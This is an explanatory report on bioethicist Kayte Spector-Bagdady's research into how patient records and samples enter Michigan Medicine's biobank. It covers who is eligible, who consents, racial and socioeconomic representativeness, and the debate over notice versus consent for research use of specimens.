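# Kayte Spector-Bagdady on consent, enrollment and who is represented in health research data

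## How patients' records and samples become research data

Kayte Spector-Bagdady is a lawyer and bioethicist at the University of Michigan Medical School. She studies how people come to be in the databases that medical researchers use, and why others are missing from them. She earned a law degree and a master's in bioethics at the University of Pennsylvania, worked as a drug and device attorney, and served as associate director of President Obama's bioethics commission. She came to Michigan in 2015 and is now the George E. Wantz Professor of Bioethics. According to her University of Michigan profile, *Kayte Spector-Bagdady, JD, MBE*, the question that unites her work is how science can use health data and still honor the people who supply it. She led a five-year grant from the National Human Genome Research Institute on how academic genetic researchers choose their data, which ran from May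 2019 to February 2024 according to NIH's *Genetic data partnerships* (2020). She also has a part in the system she studies, since she chairs the medical school's research ethics committee, advises the hospital's data release committee as its ethicist, and wrote the hospital's leaflet for patients on the subject (Spector-Bagdady, in *Research and Patient Privacy*).

### Two routes from one hospital

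A woman might see a doctor at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, about gallbladder pain and return some weeks later for surgery. She can enter research by two routes, and she may well notice only one.

Patients' records and samples can become research data through the paperwork for ordinary care. Michigan Medicine's *General Consent for Healthcare Services and Important Patient Information* (2018) covers research in a numbered list, alongside HIV testing, text messages and photography. By signing, the patient accepts that staff and trainees may use her records for research. She also donates any tissue that her surgeons remove and do not need for her care, and the hospital may pass that tissue on "to any entity for any lawful purpose". The form ends with boxes to tick for the privacy notice, care and billing, but none for research.

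HIPAA, the 1996 federal law that governs how hospitals handle identifiable health information, requires the privacy notice. In the September 2013 revision of its *Notice of Privacy Practices*, University of Michigan Health tells patients that in most cases it will not disclose such information for research without their authorization, but that a review board can approve exceptions where federal law permits. Spector-Bagdady, Tang and colleagues note in *Respecting Autonomy And Enabling Diversity* (2021) that privacy scholars call this kind of arrangement "notice and consent". The patient sees the terms and can either accept them and receive care or do neither.

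A researcher who later wants the patient's identifiable record must also satisfy the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects. It normally requires informed consent when a study uses identifiable information or specimens. Institutional review boards, the ethics boards that apply the rule, can waive consent for low-risk research, which lets researchers use identifiable records without asking each patient. In Bio-IT World's *Public More Protective Of Their Health Information Than Their Biospecimens* (2022), Spector-Bagdady says the usual grounds are that the risk is low, or that asking would be impossible because the data are very old or the patients are hard to reach again. The patient's record can therefore contribute to a study she never hears of. University of Michigan Health defends this breadth partly on grounds of fairness, telling patients in *Research & Patient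 Privacy* that researchers looking for patterns across a disease need to include everyone so that the research represents all populations.

The second route begins on the day of surgery. While the patient waits, a recruiter from the Michigan Genomics Initiative (MGI) sits down with her. MGI is a biobank, a store of donated samples linked to health data. According to Spector-Bagdady, Tang and colleagues, its designers chose the preoperative area because patients there have time to talk, the conversation does not delay the clinic, and many patients are about to have blood drawn anyway. The recruiter goes through an illustrated handout and a consent form with her and checks that she has understood before she signs. If she agrees, she fills out a short questionnaire, gives a small blood sample and gives the study team access to her electronic health record (EHR). The laboratory sequences her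 DNA and stores the remaining blood, according to Michigan Medicine's *Michigan Genomics Initiative (MGI)*.

What she signs is a broad consent, one permission for many future studies that nobody has yet specified. The handout template from the University of Michigan (2024) compares her combined sample and record to a "book" that researchers can consult for projects still unplanned. The matching consent template, also from the University of Michigan (2024), is a later version of the form that MGI used in the years of the 2021 study. It shows how much one signature covers:

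- Researchers may study any disease or health condition, and they may work abroad or for companies.
- The biobank may collect her records from any past, present or future source, including mental health and HIV records, with no expiration date.
- She receives no payment and no share in any discovery.
- She may leave at any time, though the biobank cannot retrieve material it has already shared.

She can also refuse and still have her operation, which is the main difference between the two routes. The second route also includes a person who explains the request. Both routes can cover samples, because the general care form used in the first covers leftover tissue as well as records.

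Enrolling in MGI also adds a language barrier. In 2021 its materials existed only in English, but the care form comes in other languages. A 2024 version for Michigan Medicine's school clinics, *General Consent for Healthcare Services and Important Patient Information*, sets French and English side by side. A patient who reads only French could therefore find the first route accessible but not the second.

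### When the rules stop applying

HIPAA and the Common Rule mainly protect data that can be linked to a person. Once a hospital removes names, addresses and other identifying details, the data are "de-identified" and largely fall outside both. University of Michigan Health tells patients in its *Notice of Privacy Practices* (2026) that HIPAA's privacy protections no longer cover de-identified data, which may be used for research and to train AI tools.

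Genetic data fit this scheme badly. *Clinical Genomics Big Data and Electronic Medical Records* (2017) objects that regulators still let researchers call gene sequences de-identified, which exempts the sequences from both sets of rules. In a 2026 interview, Michigan Medicine's *The Bioethics of Data and A.I. in Healthcare*, Spector-Bagdady explains that a raw genetic code carries no name, so anyone trying to trace it needs something else to match it against. Yet a long enough stretch of DNA can belong to only one person. She says lawyers have argued over this for almost twenty years, and some laws treat genetic data as always identifiable while others do not.

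The two regimes also differ in what patients must be told. *Revised Common Rule Changes to the Consent Process and Consent Form* explains that, under the revised rule, a consent form for research that collects identifiable material must state whether researchers may remove the identifiers and reuse the material. This requirement does not apply to the general consent form for clinical care. The same person can therefore have different levels of protection as a patient and as a research participant, even within one institution. Spector-Bagdady says in the interview that Michigan recently updated its clinical consent form to give everyone the same information regardless of what the law requires.

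### Four places to drop out

Neither route includes everyone. To end up in a biobank like MGI, a person has to become a patient at the hospital, meet the recruitment criteria, meet a recruiter, and agree. The chances at these four steps multiply, so modest differences between groups compound. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a region has 100,000 residents, 80,000 in group A and 20,000 in group B.

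| Step | Group A: pass rate | Group A: remaining | Group B: pass rate | Group B: remaining | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the region | – | 80,000 | – | 20,000 | 20.0% |
| Becomes a patient | 50% | 40,000 | 40% | 8,000 | 16.7% |
| Meets the criteria | 10% | 4,000 | 8% | 640 | 13.8% |
| Meets a recruiter | 90% | 3,600 | 75% | 480 | 11.8% |
| Agrees to join | 75% | 2,700 | 50% | 240 | 8.2% |

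Group B makes up a fifth of the region but only a twelfth of the biobank. Refusal explains only part of this drop, because group B's share would still have fallen to 11.8 percent if both groups had agreed at the same rate. A group's underrepresentation in a biobank is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that its members are unwilling to take part.

If the hospital in this example keeps no record of whom its recruiters approached, an analyst who sees that 240 of the 640 eligible people in group B enrolled will conclude that 62.5 percent declined. In fact, only half of the people recruiters asked declined, and the others who did not enroll were never asked. The same error is possible with MGI. Its recruiters aimed to approach every adult surgical patient having blood drawn, but they worked during typical surgical hours, and the 2021 study had no data on whom they reached.

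Real cases support each of the four steps. For the first, Spector-Bagdady notes in *Even with New EMR Release from 'All of US,' the United States* that researchers who recruit in waiting rooms get a sample that reflects the people sitting there, who likely have insurance. Only this step also limits data taken from records, since a hospital's records cover all of its patients and nobody else.

At the second step, MGI recruited in a surgical waiting area, so its recruiters met a group in which older white men were more common than among the hospital's patients as a whole. Spector-Bagdady and her coauthors found that eligibility changed the biobank's demographics about as much as consent did, and more for some characteristics. According to Michigan Medicine's *Michigan Genomics Initiative*, the biobank now accepts saliva as well as blood, sends recruiters outside the hospital, and holds data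 from more than 89,000 participants across 15 studies.

A German emergency department illustrates the third step. In *Broad consent in the emergency department* (2025), 58.8 percent of 535 patients gave broad consent, but those 535 were only the patients whom the study nurse could approach. Groups also differ in how often they refuse. *Evolving demographics of eligible patient population can impact enrollment of a biomarker* (2025) suggests that study teams may need to over-sample, asking more people in the groups that agree less often, and Spector-Bagdady draws the same lesson for Michigan.

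People can also drop out after they join. All of Us, a federal research biobank, has concentrated on recruiting people whom earlier research left out. *Long-Term Engagement of Diverse Study Cohorts in Decentralized Research* (2025) reports that the data the biobank's participants later supplied were less representative than the participants themselves, because some groups stayed more engaged than others.

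### Representative of whom?

Representativeness is how closely the people in a dataset match a stated target population. People often use the word with different targets in mind, so it means little until they name one.

A biobank's participants can be compared with the hospital's own patients, as the 2021 study does. This is a sensible standard if the aim is to build a tool for that hospital. Another standard is the national population. A biobank could mirror Michigan Medicine's patients exactly and still look unlike the United States, because the patients reflect who lives nearby and who can get care. Spector-Bagdady and her coauthors warn that matching the patient population can reproduce those inequities in access. They also mention a third standard, the demographic distribution of disease, by which participants in a biobank for an illness of old age should be older than the general population.

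Having enough people in each group to analyze is a separate goal, and it can conflict with the others. A biobank of 50,000 people that perfectly mirrored its country would include 500 members of a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. If a disease affects one person in a hundred, about five of them would have it, which is far too few for a useful comparison. The biobank could recruit more of the group than its share of the population, but it would then resemble the country less. Even that may not be enough for genetics. Roughly 80 percent of All of Us participants come from historically underrepresented communities, but Spector-Bagdady notes that they sometimes differ too much from one another for genomic studies, which often need large numbers of similar people. Researchers may therefore still have to combine several databases.

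Measuring representation also requires choosing which characteristics to count. The Michigan records hold race as patients or their guardians reported it, from a short list: American Indian and Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander, White, or other. Race often does not match genetic ancestry, meaning the populations from which a person's DNA descends, though the two often overlap. Spector-Bagdady, for example, is an Ashkenazi Jewish woman. The consumer company 23andMe tests for three variants of the BRCA genes, linked to breast and ovarian cancer, that researchers identified through women of that ancestry. The hospital's list would not distinguish her from other patients who tick "White".

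Whether ancestry or self-identified race matters more depends on the research. Diversity of ancestry is useful for linking genetic variants to disease, while self-identified race is more relevant to studying the effects of racism on health. Spector-Bagdady (2023) adds in *Consent Does Not Scale* that researchers sometimes use race as a stand-in for social conditions, a practice now under critical review. An enrollment study that counts patients by race therefore gives only a rough idea of how much genetic diversity a biobank has gained or lost.

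### Two principles

Two relevant principles of American research ethics appear in the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote after the public learned in the 1970s of the US Public Health Service's research on sexually transmitted disease in Tuskegee, Alabama. The subjects had not given informed consent. Spector-Bagdady adds that the research would have been wrong even if they had, because researchers should not use one group of people for the benefit of another.

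The first complaint rests on respect for persons, which generally obliges researchers to honor people's autonomy by letting them choose whether to take part. The second rests on justice, which in her work also means that researchers should make sure advances in health apply to, and reach, a diverse range of communities. At Michigan, the biobank seems to suit respect for persons because the people in it gave broad consent, but they are a less diverse group than the hospital's patients. The clinical records seem to suit justice because they cover the full range of patients, though few of those patients gave any research consent beyond the general form.

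## Enrollment records: who was eligible for the Michigan biobank and who joined

Spector-Bagdady and colleagues used Michigan Medicine's existing records to compare the hospital's patients with the biobank's participants. They started with all 1,242,826 adults who had an inpatient or outpatient visit between April 29, 2012 and December 11, 2019. Of these, 95,206 (7.7 percent) were eligible for MGI, and 67,687 of those eligible (71.1 percent) enrolled. Earlier researchers had mostly studied enrollment in clinical research, asked people whether they would join a hypothetical biobank, or reviewed studies that were not designed to record consent. With the Michigan records, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues could follow one population through both eligibility and enrollment.

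| | All patients | Eligible | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,242,826 | 95,206 | 67,687 |
| Median age | 50.7 | 56.2 | 56.0 |
| Female | 56.0% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| White | 69.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Asian | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Black | 7.3% | 7.0% | 5.1% |
| Other or unknown race | 18.2% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Hispanic | 2.3% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Unknown ethnicity | 20.6% | 3.5% | 3.3% |

The researchers compared groups by relative risk, a term from epidemiology that here means one group's rate of taking part divided by another's. A value of 1 means no difference. In this study, 52.4 percent of eligible Black patients enrolled, compared with 73.6 percent of eligible White patients, which gives a relative risk of about 0.71. Dividing the rates of declining instead, 47.6 percent by 26.4 percent, gives 1.8. Both figures describe the same gap, but "almost twice as likely to decline" sounds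 much worse than "29 percent less likely to join". To separate the two steps, the researchers estimated the relative risk at each step while controlling for the other, by repeatedly resampling the records.

They also tested whether each difference could be due to chance, using a strict threshold because they made many comparisons. But with this many patients, even trivial differences can pass, so the size of a difference is more informative than its statistical significance.

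### Age, sex, race and neighborhood

The age and sex makeup of the group changed almost entirely at the eligibility step. The median age of eligible patients was more than five years higher than that of all patients, because MGI recruited before surgery and surgical patients are older. Patients younger than the hospital's median consented at a rate of 71.3 percent and older ones at 70.9 percent, so the median age of those who enrolled was only 0.2 years lower than that of those eligible. The true age gap between patients and participants may be slightly wider than the table shows, since the researchers took the ages of the hospital's patients from their latest visit. Men and women consented at nearly the same rate, and the slight shift toward men came entirely from who was eligible.

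Among eligible patients, Asian and Black patients were almost twice as likely as White patients to decline consent. The rates were 48.1 percent for Asian patients, 47.6 percent for Black patients and 26.4 percent for White patients. Hispanic patients declined at a rate of 37.1 percent, about 1.3 times the rate for non-Hispanic patients. Every non-White group except American Indian and Alaska Native patients was less likely than White patients both to be eligible and to enroll.

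To measure socioeconomic status, the researchers matched each patient's address to an index of neighborhood disadvantage, on which higher scores mean more disadvantage. Black participants came from somewhat better-off neighborhoods than the hospital's Black patients in general (a median score of 0.138 against 0.148), while White participants came from slightly worse-off neighborhoods than its White patients (0.069 against 0.067). Participants as a whole lived in better-off areas than patients as a whole (0.071 against 0.074). This is possible because White people made up a larger share of participants than of patients, and White patients tended to live in less disadvantaged neighborhoods.

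These shifts are small compared with the difference between the median scores of Black and White patients at the hospital (0.148 and 0.067). Still, they mean that a biobank can lose Black patients and also be left with a less typical group of them. A count by race alone would not show the second problem.

### Eligibility or consent?

In the table, the Black share falls by only 0.3 percentage points at the eligibility step and by 1.9 points at the consent step. The first figure understates the fall because the hospital recorded race far more completely for surgical patients than for others. Race was "other" or unknown for 18.2 percent of all patients but for only 4.2 percent of eligible ones. When people of unknown race drop out of a pool, the share of every recorded group goes up. This also exaggerates the rise in the White share, from 69.8 to 86.7 percent.

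A rough correction is to count only White, Black and Asian patients. Spector-Bagdady and colleagues did not publish the figures below, which were calculated for this report from the study's rounded percentages. The last two columns show what the biobank would have looked like if one of the two steps had affected all three groups equally.

| | All patients | Eligible | Enrolled | Enrolled, if consent rates were equal | Enrolled, if eligibility rates were equal |
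|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 85.3% | 90.5% | 93.1% | 90.5% | 89.1% |
| Black | 8.9% | 7.3% | 5.3% | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| Asian | 5.7% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 4.2% |

If consent rates were equal, enrolled patients would have the same makeup as eligible patients. The last column applies each group's actual consent rate to its share of all patients. For Black patients, multiplying 8.9 by 0.524 and dividing by the sum of the products for all three groups gives 6.6 percent.

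Whether eligibility or consent matters more therefore differs by group. Equal eligibility would have raised the Asian share from 1.6 to 4.2 percent, compared with only 2.2 percent for equal consent. Equal consent would have raised the Black share slightly more than equal eligibility. A hospital that worked only on its consent conversation would recover much of the lost Black share but very little of the lost Asian share.

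The calculation assumes that patients with no recorded race have the same racial mix as the other patients at the same step. Nobody knows whether that is true, and it affects how much of the fall in the Black share each step explains. If none of the patients in the "other or unknown" row were Black, the Black share would fall from 7.3 to 7.0 to 5.1 percent, and consent would explain nearly all of the drop. If those patients were twice as likely to be Black as the rest, the share would fall from about 10.5 to 7.6 to 5.5 percent, and eligibility would explain more than half. The result for Asian patients depends much less on the assumption. Even if none of the patients in that row were Asian, the Asian share would still drop from 4.7 to 2.1 percent at the eligibility step, and then only to 1.5 percent.

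The same adjustment, leaving out everyone of unknown ethnicity, puts the Hispanic share at 2.9 percent of patients, 2.3 percent of those eligible and 2.0 percent of those enrolled. Eligibility therefore accounts for about two thirds of the fall, although Spector-Bagdady and colleagues attribute the lower Hispanic share in the biobank mainly to consent.

### What "declined" means

The study's decline rates count every eligible patient who did not enroll, including any whom recruiters never approached. Spector-Bagdady and colleagues cite other research in which Black patients said they had not enrolled in studies because nobody had asked them.

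Missed approaches could easily explain some of the enrollment gap, but probably not all of it. If recruiters reached every eligible White patient, and Black patients agreed just as often as White patients when asked, recruiters would have had to miss about 29 percent of eligible Black patients to produce the observed gap. That seems a lot for a team that aimed to approach everyone.

The records also don't include patients' reasons for not joining. A patient might have distrusted the hospital, disliked the terms, felt too anxious before surgery to think about joining, or been unable to read the English-only form. The language barrier would raise the decline rate if patients who could not read English were counted as eligible, and lower eligibility if they were excluded. Either way, it would probably affect Asian and Hispanic patients most.

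Finally, this is one academic hospital in one part of Michigan. The researchers themselves call for studies elsewhere before anyone generalizes from it.

### Biobanks with open doors

MGI drew on surgical patients, so an obvious remedy is to open enrollment to all patients. Geisinger, a health system in rural Pennsylvania, has long done this with its MyCode biobank. Patients can join in person or through the online patient portal, and the forms come in English and Spanish. Jones, Strande and colleagues (2022), in *A RE-AIM Framework Analysis of DNA-Based Population Screening*, report that 215,078 of the 316,612 people MyCode had approached by August 2020 agreed, or 68 percent, close to MGI's 71 percent. Geisinger also kept a record of whom it approached, which Michigan lacked.

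Based on counts from Jones and colleagues, Black patients were 5.3 percent of all Geisinger patients, about 3.0 percent of those approached and 2.7 percent of those who consented. For Hispanic patients, the figures were 5.2, 3.1 and 2.9 percent. Most of the drop in both groups' shares came before patients were approached, even though every patient was formally eligible. About 60 percent of the Black patients approached had a current consent on file, compared with 69 percent of White patients, a smaller gap than Michigan's. The rate for Asian and Pacific Islander patients was 50 percent.

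These comparisons are somewhat rough. The people without a current consent include 18,355 who had not yet renewed an older one and who may have had no objection to taking part. Age may also partly explain the difference between patients and those approached, because a quarter of all Geisinger patients were 20 or younger. Another likely factor is how often people come in, since a program that enrolls people when they come for care will mostly reach those who come often. About 62 percent of those who consented had a Geisinger primary care doctor, compared with 29 percent of all patients, and the figure was almost as high among those who had not consented.

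Our Future Health, a British program that opened in October 2022 and hopes to recruit five million adults, does not depend on hospital visits. Any adult living in the United Kingdom can sign up online, and the program sends letters to people who live near its appointment centers. About 4.5 percent of the people and households it writes to end up consenting, according to Cook, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Profile*. By June 2025, 2.46 million people had consented, and 1.42 million of them had also completed a questionnaire and given a usable blood sample. The second group compares with the census as follows:

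- Black participants were 1.5 percent, against 3.3 percent of UK adults.
- Asian participants were 5.3 percent, against 7.9 percent.
- People from the most deprived fifth of areas were 10.9 percent, against 20 percent.
- People aged 18 to 29 were 7.5 percent, against 18.7 percent.

Some of this loss came after consent. People from the most deprived areas were 13.1 percent of those who consented, and the young were 10.0 percent, so both groups were less likely than others to finish the questionnaire and attend an appointment. The program's ethnicity figures can mislead in the same way as Michigan's, because the program collects ethnicity only through the questionnaire and had none for 19.4 percent of those who consented. White people were 89.3 percent of those who consented and whose ethnicity was known, and 90.3 percent of full participants. Counting people of unknown ethnicity lowers the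 White share at consent to 72.0 percent, which makes the increase look much larger.

The pattern has persisted as the program has grown. In September 2026, Straub, Benonisdottir and colleagues found in *Phenomic profiles and disease patterns of 1.9 million participants* that the most deprived groups and all but one minority ethnic group were still underrepresented. They also point out that the program's size partly makes up for this. It has over 40,000 Asian participants under 40, more than any other British cohort.

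### What Michigan changed

The Michigan findings led to changes before the paper was in print. In *How bias can creep into medical databanks that drive precision health*, the medical center's own account of the study, Gavin reports that the university had revised its recruitment and the racial and ethnic categories that patients can choose for their records. Recruiters still worked in the surgical waiting area, but people could now also join with a saliva kit sent by mail. According to CareEvolution, which supplies the biobank's enrollment app, eligibility widened from English-speaking surgical patients to all Michigan Medicine patients and then to people anywhere in the country. MGI laid some of the groundwork before the study was published, when it began enrolling people through the app in 2019.

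The wider effort is carried out mainly through a study called MY PART, short for "Michigan and You – Partnering to Advance Research Together". Michigan Medicine invites any adult living in the United States to join online. Participants answer health surveys, share their medical records, and either mail in saliva or have blood drawn at one of the hospital's laboratories, and they receive $25. The University of Michigan's *Michigan and You* describes the aim as enrolling people who reflect the diversity of the United States. The 2021 study's target was instead the hospital's own patients.

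The only public result seems to come from a student's conference abstract. *MY-PART study* (Turk, Hayek and Houghtby, 2023) reports more than 3,000 samples, 30 percent of them from people who were not White, compared with 14 percent in MGI. So MY PART reached a more diverse group, but a small one. Adding 3,000 such participants to 87,000 others, of whom 14 percent were not White, would raise the non-White share to about 14.5 percent. The abstract does not include the number of people the team contacted, so it does not show whether consent rates improved.

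Elsewhere, mailed kits and email invitations have not closed the gap by themselves. The University of Washington emailed 40,857 of its patients an offer of free genetic screening by saliva kit. Rao, Kaganovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic yield of genetic screening in a diverse, community-ascertained cohort*, report that 7.1 percent enrolled overall, but only 3.3 percent of African American patients did, against about 12 percent of White patients. Of those invited, 87 percent never clicked the link, and African American patients were the least likely to click it. More than a third of the people who requested a kit did not return it with a signed consent form. The final group was still diverse, with White people making up less than a quarter of it, because the team had deliberately invited mostly members of racial and ethnic minorities.

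A remote program that does not choose whom to invite in this way can end up with participants who are less diverse than the patients it tried to recruit. *Decentralized subject recruitment for a prospective community surveillance system* (2025) describes an effort to recruit 231,099 patients in four states. Four percent consented, and 89.6 percent of them were non-Hispanic White, compared with 82.1 percent of those who did not consent.

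In-person recruitment in communities has a better record, though the evidence is thin. *Scoping Review of Barriers and Facilitators to Recruitment of Black People* (2024), which covers research using samples from people with cancer, found only three studies that had measured whether a recruitment strategy worked. In one, African Americans were 70 percent of the people who enrolled through community recruitment and 26 percent of those who enrolled through hospitals. The difference shows how much the place of recruitment affects who ends up in a study, but not whether people were any more willing to join when asked. In another, a long email invitation alone recruited 2.6 percent of prostate cancer survivors. Advance notice, a shorter email and a gift card raised the rate to 18 percent.

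Recent descriptions of Michigan's biobank give its size but no breakdown by race, so they don't show whether its makeup has changed. The University of Michigan's *Request for Proposals* (2025) reports more than 90,000 participants, and *Clinical associations with a polygenic predisposition* (2024) reports that about 91,000 people had consented by February 2023. The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, but if the biobank has grown as slowly as they suggest, new participants can hardly have changed its overall makeup.

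Studies that used the biobank show the same pattern. *Clinical associations with a polygenic predisposition* used an earlier release of the genetic data, in which 59,910 of 70,266 participants (85 percent) were of European ancestry. *Genetic variants associated with sepsis-associated acute kidney injury* (2024) included only patients of European ancestry because MGI had too few others for a fuller analysis. In July 2026, *The genetic architecture of fibromyalgia across 2.5 million individuals* still described MGI as a biobank of patients "recruited primarily during surgical encounters".

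## Public surveys and the argument over consent

Spector-Bagdady has relied mostly on surveys to learn what patients would want hospitals to tell them or ask them, because hospital records can show that a patient did not join a biobank but not what she would have wanted. For *Encouraging Participation And Transparency In Biobank Research* (2018), she and her colleagues asked a nationally representative group of 886 US adults about a scenario in which companies got access to leftover samples in a university or hospital biobank. Only 23 percent were comfortable with this, and 67 percent wanted clear notice of it. Asked about the profits, 62 percent said they should go only to future research, and 41 percent supported sharing them with the public. These figures total more than 100 percent, so at least a few people endorsed both.

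The researchers derived a standard from these answers that they call "disclosure plus". A biobank would tell potential donors that companies might use their samples and explain what happens to the money. The revised Common Rule often already requires the first part. Spector-Bagdady worries that a biobank may put donors off if it discloses only the legal minimum, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Why data silos need uniform disclosure regulations*.

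The survey does not seem to have tested whether the extra explanation helps. The senior author, Jodyn Platt, says in Gavin's *Survey Offers Hospital Biobanks a Lesson in Gaining Patient Trust* that disclosing commercial interests makes people less likely to participate and that telling them about reinvestment will "encourage participation". But the respondents only read a scenario and answered questions about it. To support the second claim, the researchers would have had to give only some people the explanation and compare how many in each group agreed to donate. "Disclosure plus" is a reasonable inference from what people said they wanted done with the money.

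The first claim has better support. De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues surveyed 1,599 US adults in June 2014 about a fictional biobank (*Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent for Donations*, 2016). About 68 percent were willing to donate under "blanket consent", the survey's name for broad consent with a review committee. The figure was 55 percent when the question added that the research might produce patents and profits for companies, according to Live Science's *Most Americans Say They Would Donate Tissue to Research*. That question also mentioned that most new drugs come from companies, so a reminder of the public benefit did not prevent the drop. A promise to reinvest the profits might work better, but the survey did not test one.

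### Who wants notice, and of what

The 2022 survey, which Spector-Bagdady and her colleagues published as a research letter in *JAMA*, asked 2,054 US adults about notice in more detail. Respondents first watched a video about a fictitious patient and learned the rules on who could use her data. According to the University of Michigan's *Whether it's medical records, blood or tissue, patients want to know*, they then rated on a four-point scale how strongly they agreed that they would want to be notified in each of eight situations. The situations differed in whether the material was health information or a specimen, whether it was identifiable, and whether a university or a company would use it.

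Spector-Bagdady reports that a majority of respondents said it was "very true" that they were interested in being notified of commercial use of their specimens, even without identifying details. According to Bio-IT World, only about 40 percent were interested in being notified when a university used de-identified material. Respondents also wanted notice about their health information more than about their specimens. That preference is relevant to a 2015 federal proposal that would have treated all specimens as identifiable, and so normally subject to consent, without changing the rules for de-identified records. Regulators dropped the proposal because of its likely costs and its effect on research, but they may return to it.

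Small changes in the question can produce very different answers. In a 2023 survey of 480 Michigan Medicine patients, reported by Spector-Bagdady, Ryan and colleagues in *Lessons for a learning health system*, 97.9 percent agreed that hospitals should tell patients how they use health information and specimens. That question was about what hospitals owe patients in general, while respondents to the national survey said what they wanted for themselves in a specific case. In *A survey of patient perspectives on the research use of health information*, 63.5 percent of patients were comfortable with researchers using their de-identified health information without consent, but 61 percent thought they should be able to withdraw consent.

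People's willingness to share also depends on the type of data. *Public perspectives on increased data sharing in health research* reports that more than 70 percent of participants would share de-identified data with health technology companies, but only 44 percent would share genetic data with them. A survey that asks about "health data" in general therefore probably overstates support for a genetic biobank.

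### From opinions to enrollment

People can dislike a practice and still go along with it. Only 23 percent of people in the 2018 survey were comfortable with commercial access, but 55 percent in the 2014 survey would have donated anyway. The samples and questions differed, so the gap is only suggestive. Within the 2014 survey alone, however, a third of those willing to donate under blanket consent called it unacceptable as a policy.

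De Vries and colleagues asked respondents to judge five policies, each with a description of its drawbacks:

| Policy | Unacceptable | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket consent | 43.6% | 37.8% |
| Blanket consent, with a warning that some research may raise moral concerns | 28.1% | 4.2% |
| Blanket consent, with information on current projects and a right to withdraw | 29.2% | 6.2% |
| Blanket consent, except for types of research the donor rules out | 34.9% | 6.8% |
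| Separate consent for every study | 43.0% | 45.0% |

Defenders of individual consent can cite the first row, but the last row is equally strong evidence against their position. Many people rejected both extremes, and fewer objected to the compromises. The warning drew the fewest objections, though it gives donors no more control than plain blanket consent.

These judgments may be a poor guide to who would enroll. *Public attitudes toward consent and data sharing in biobank research* describes an experiment in which 13,000 patients from 11 US health systems each considered one of three hypothetical biobanks. One let donors choose among types of research and controlled access to the data, another used broad consent with the same controls, and the third used broad consent with open data sharing. Overall, 66 percent said they would be willing to take part, and the figure did not differ between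 the three. De Vries and colleagues cite an earlier review that helps to reconcile the two results. It found that slight majorities accepted broad consent when it was the only choice, but only a minority favored it when they could compare it with others. The experiment is closer to the situation of a patient in a surgical waiting room, who sees only one form, while asking people to compare options is more useful for deciding which form a hospital should offer.

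Even the experiment measured only intentions. Just 15.8 percent of the eligible patients completed it, and people who ignore a survey may also ignore a biobank's invitation. The 66 percent it found is close to the 71 percent who enrolled when asked in person at Michigan, but far above the 7 percent who enrolled when the University of Washington emailed them. The way a biobank contacts people can evidently affect enrollment much more than their general goodwill toward it.

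The evidence on race is mixed. In the experiment, patients who were White, more educated or less religious were more willing to take part. In the 2014 survey, Black respondents were no more likely than White ones to find blanket consent unacceptable, and they were less likely to call it the worst option. This could mean that the breadth of the form had little to do with the higher decline rates among Black patients at Michigan. But De Vries and colleagues adjusted for trust in research and worry about privacy, which would have hidden any racial difference caused by Black respondents trusting researchers less. The survey also had too few Asian respondents to analyze separately, although Asian patients had the highest decline rate at Michigan.

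Trust can also change with how people are treated. The *Scoping Review of Barriers and Facilitators to Recruitment of Black People* describes one study in which the strongest predictor of taking part was patients' satisfaction with their provider's communication, including the time spent discussing research risks and benefits.

### The case for telling without asking

In the 2021 paper on Michigan's enrollment, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues call autonomy and justice equally critical and argue that a hospital does not have to choose between them. They say justice means adopting methods that keep the two goals from conflicting for historically excluded communities. For a biobank, this would mean recruiting in more places and languages, and responding to what different communities think of the risks and benefits.

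This is a good aim for recruitment, although the mailed kits and open enrollment that other programs have tried have not closed the gap. It is less help with records and leftover tissue that a hospital already holds, because nobody recruits the patients they come from. Spector-Bagdady takes up the leftover tissue in her 2023 commentary, *Consent Does Not Scale*, whose title comes from the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog. Her argument has four steps:

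1. Asking for, recording and sometimes withdrawing consent for every specimen would cost too much at the scale research needs. It could also narrow the range of people included, because groups consent at different rates.
2. When the risk is low, the public interest in research generally outweighs a patient's interest in being asked.
3. Commercial use is a harder case. Patients are more likely to want notice of it, and not all commercial research serves the public good, so a hospital can hardly justify saying nothing.
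4. Notice without a right to refuse is unlikely to reduce the number of specimens. Hospitals should therefore give it, even if few patients read it.

The second step follows the federal government's reasoning. After six years of debate, regulators acknowledged that most of the public seemed to want consent for research on de-identified specimens. They declined to require it because doing so would "allow autonomy to trump beneficence and justice" and result in fewer specimens from fewer sources.

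The claim about cost is the easiest to challenge. *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data* describes how Radboudumc, a Dutch hospital, began using an online patient portal in January 2020 to ask all new patients for consent to research on their records and leftover tissue. If hospitals can request most consent through software, the process may scale better than it did on paper. The concern about who consents would remain, and could grow if some groups use the portal less.

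Her argument might also seem to treat public opinion inconsistently, because she counts the public's preference for notice as a reason to give it but does not let the preference for consent settle whether consent is required. In the Bio-IT World interview she says that when the risk is very low and the benefit to the community great, "it really shouldn't be a democracy". The two positions are consistent if preferences are one consideration among others, since notice places little burden on research and consent may place a heavy one. Her argument then depends on whether the burden of notice is as light as she thinks, and whether notice gives patients anything of value.

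### Is notice without a choice respectful?

Spector-Bagdady explains that a full conversation about commercial use increases people's knowledge and makes them less willing to consent, at least hypothetically. A disclosure inside a form that patients sign during ordinary care does neither. Such a disclosure may deter few patients because most learn little from it. Even after a proper consent discussion, patients may not remember much. In *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare*, a study at a Canadian hospital, only 20 percent of biobank participants recalled hearing that for-profit drug companies might use their samples.

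Notice has some value even when most patients don't read it, because it lets the few who care find out and object, and gives the hospital a reason to keep to practices it can defend in public. But a patient who objects may not be able to go elsewhere for care. In the focus groups that accompanied the 2023 Michigan survey, one participant called the lack of an opt-out "absolutely wrong", and another said that changing hospitals could cost far more because of insurance. Most of the 33 participants were still positive or ambivalent about the hospital after seeing its materials.

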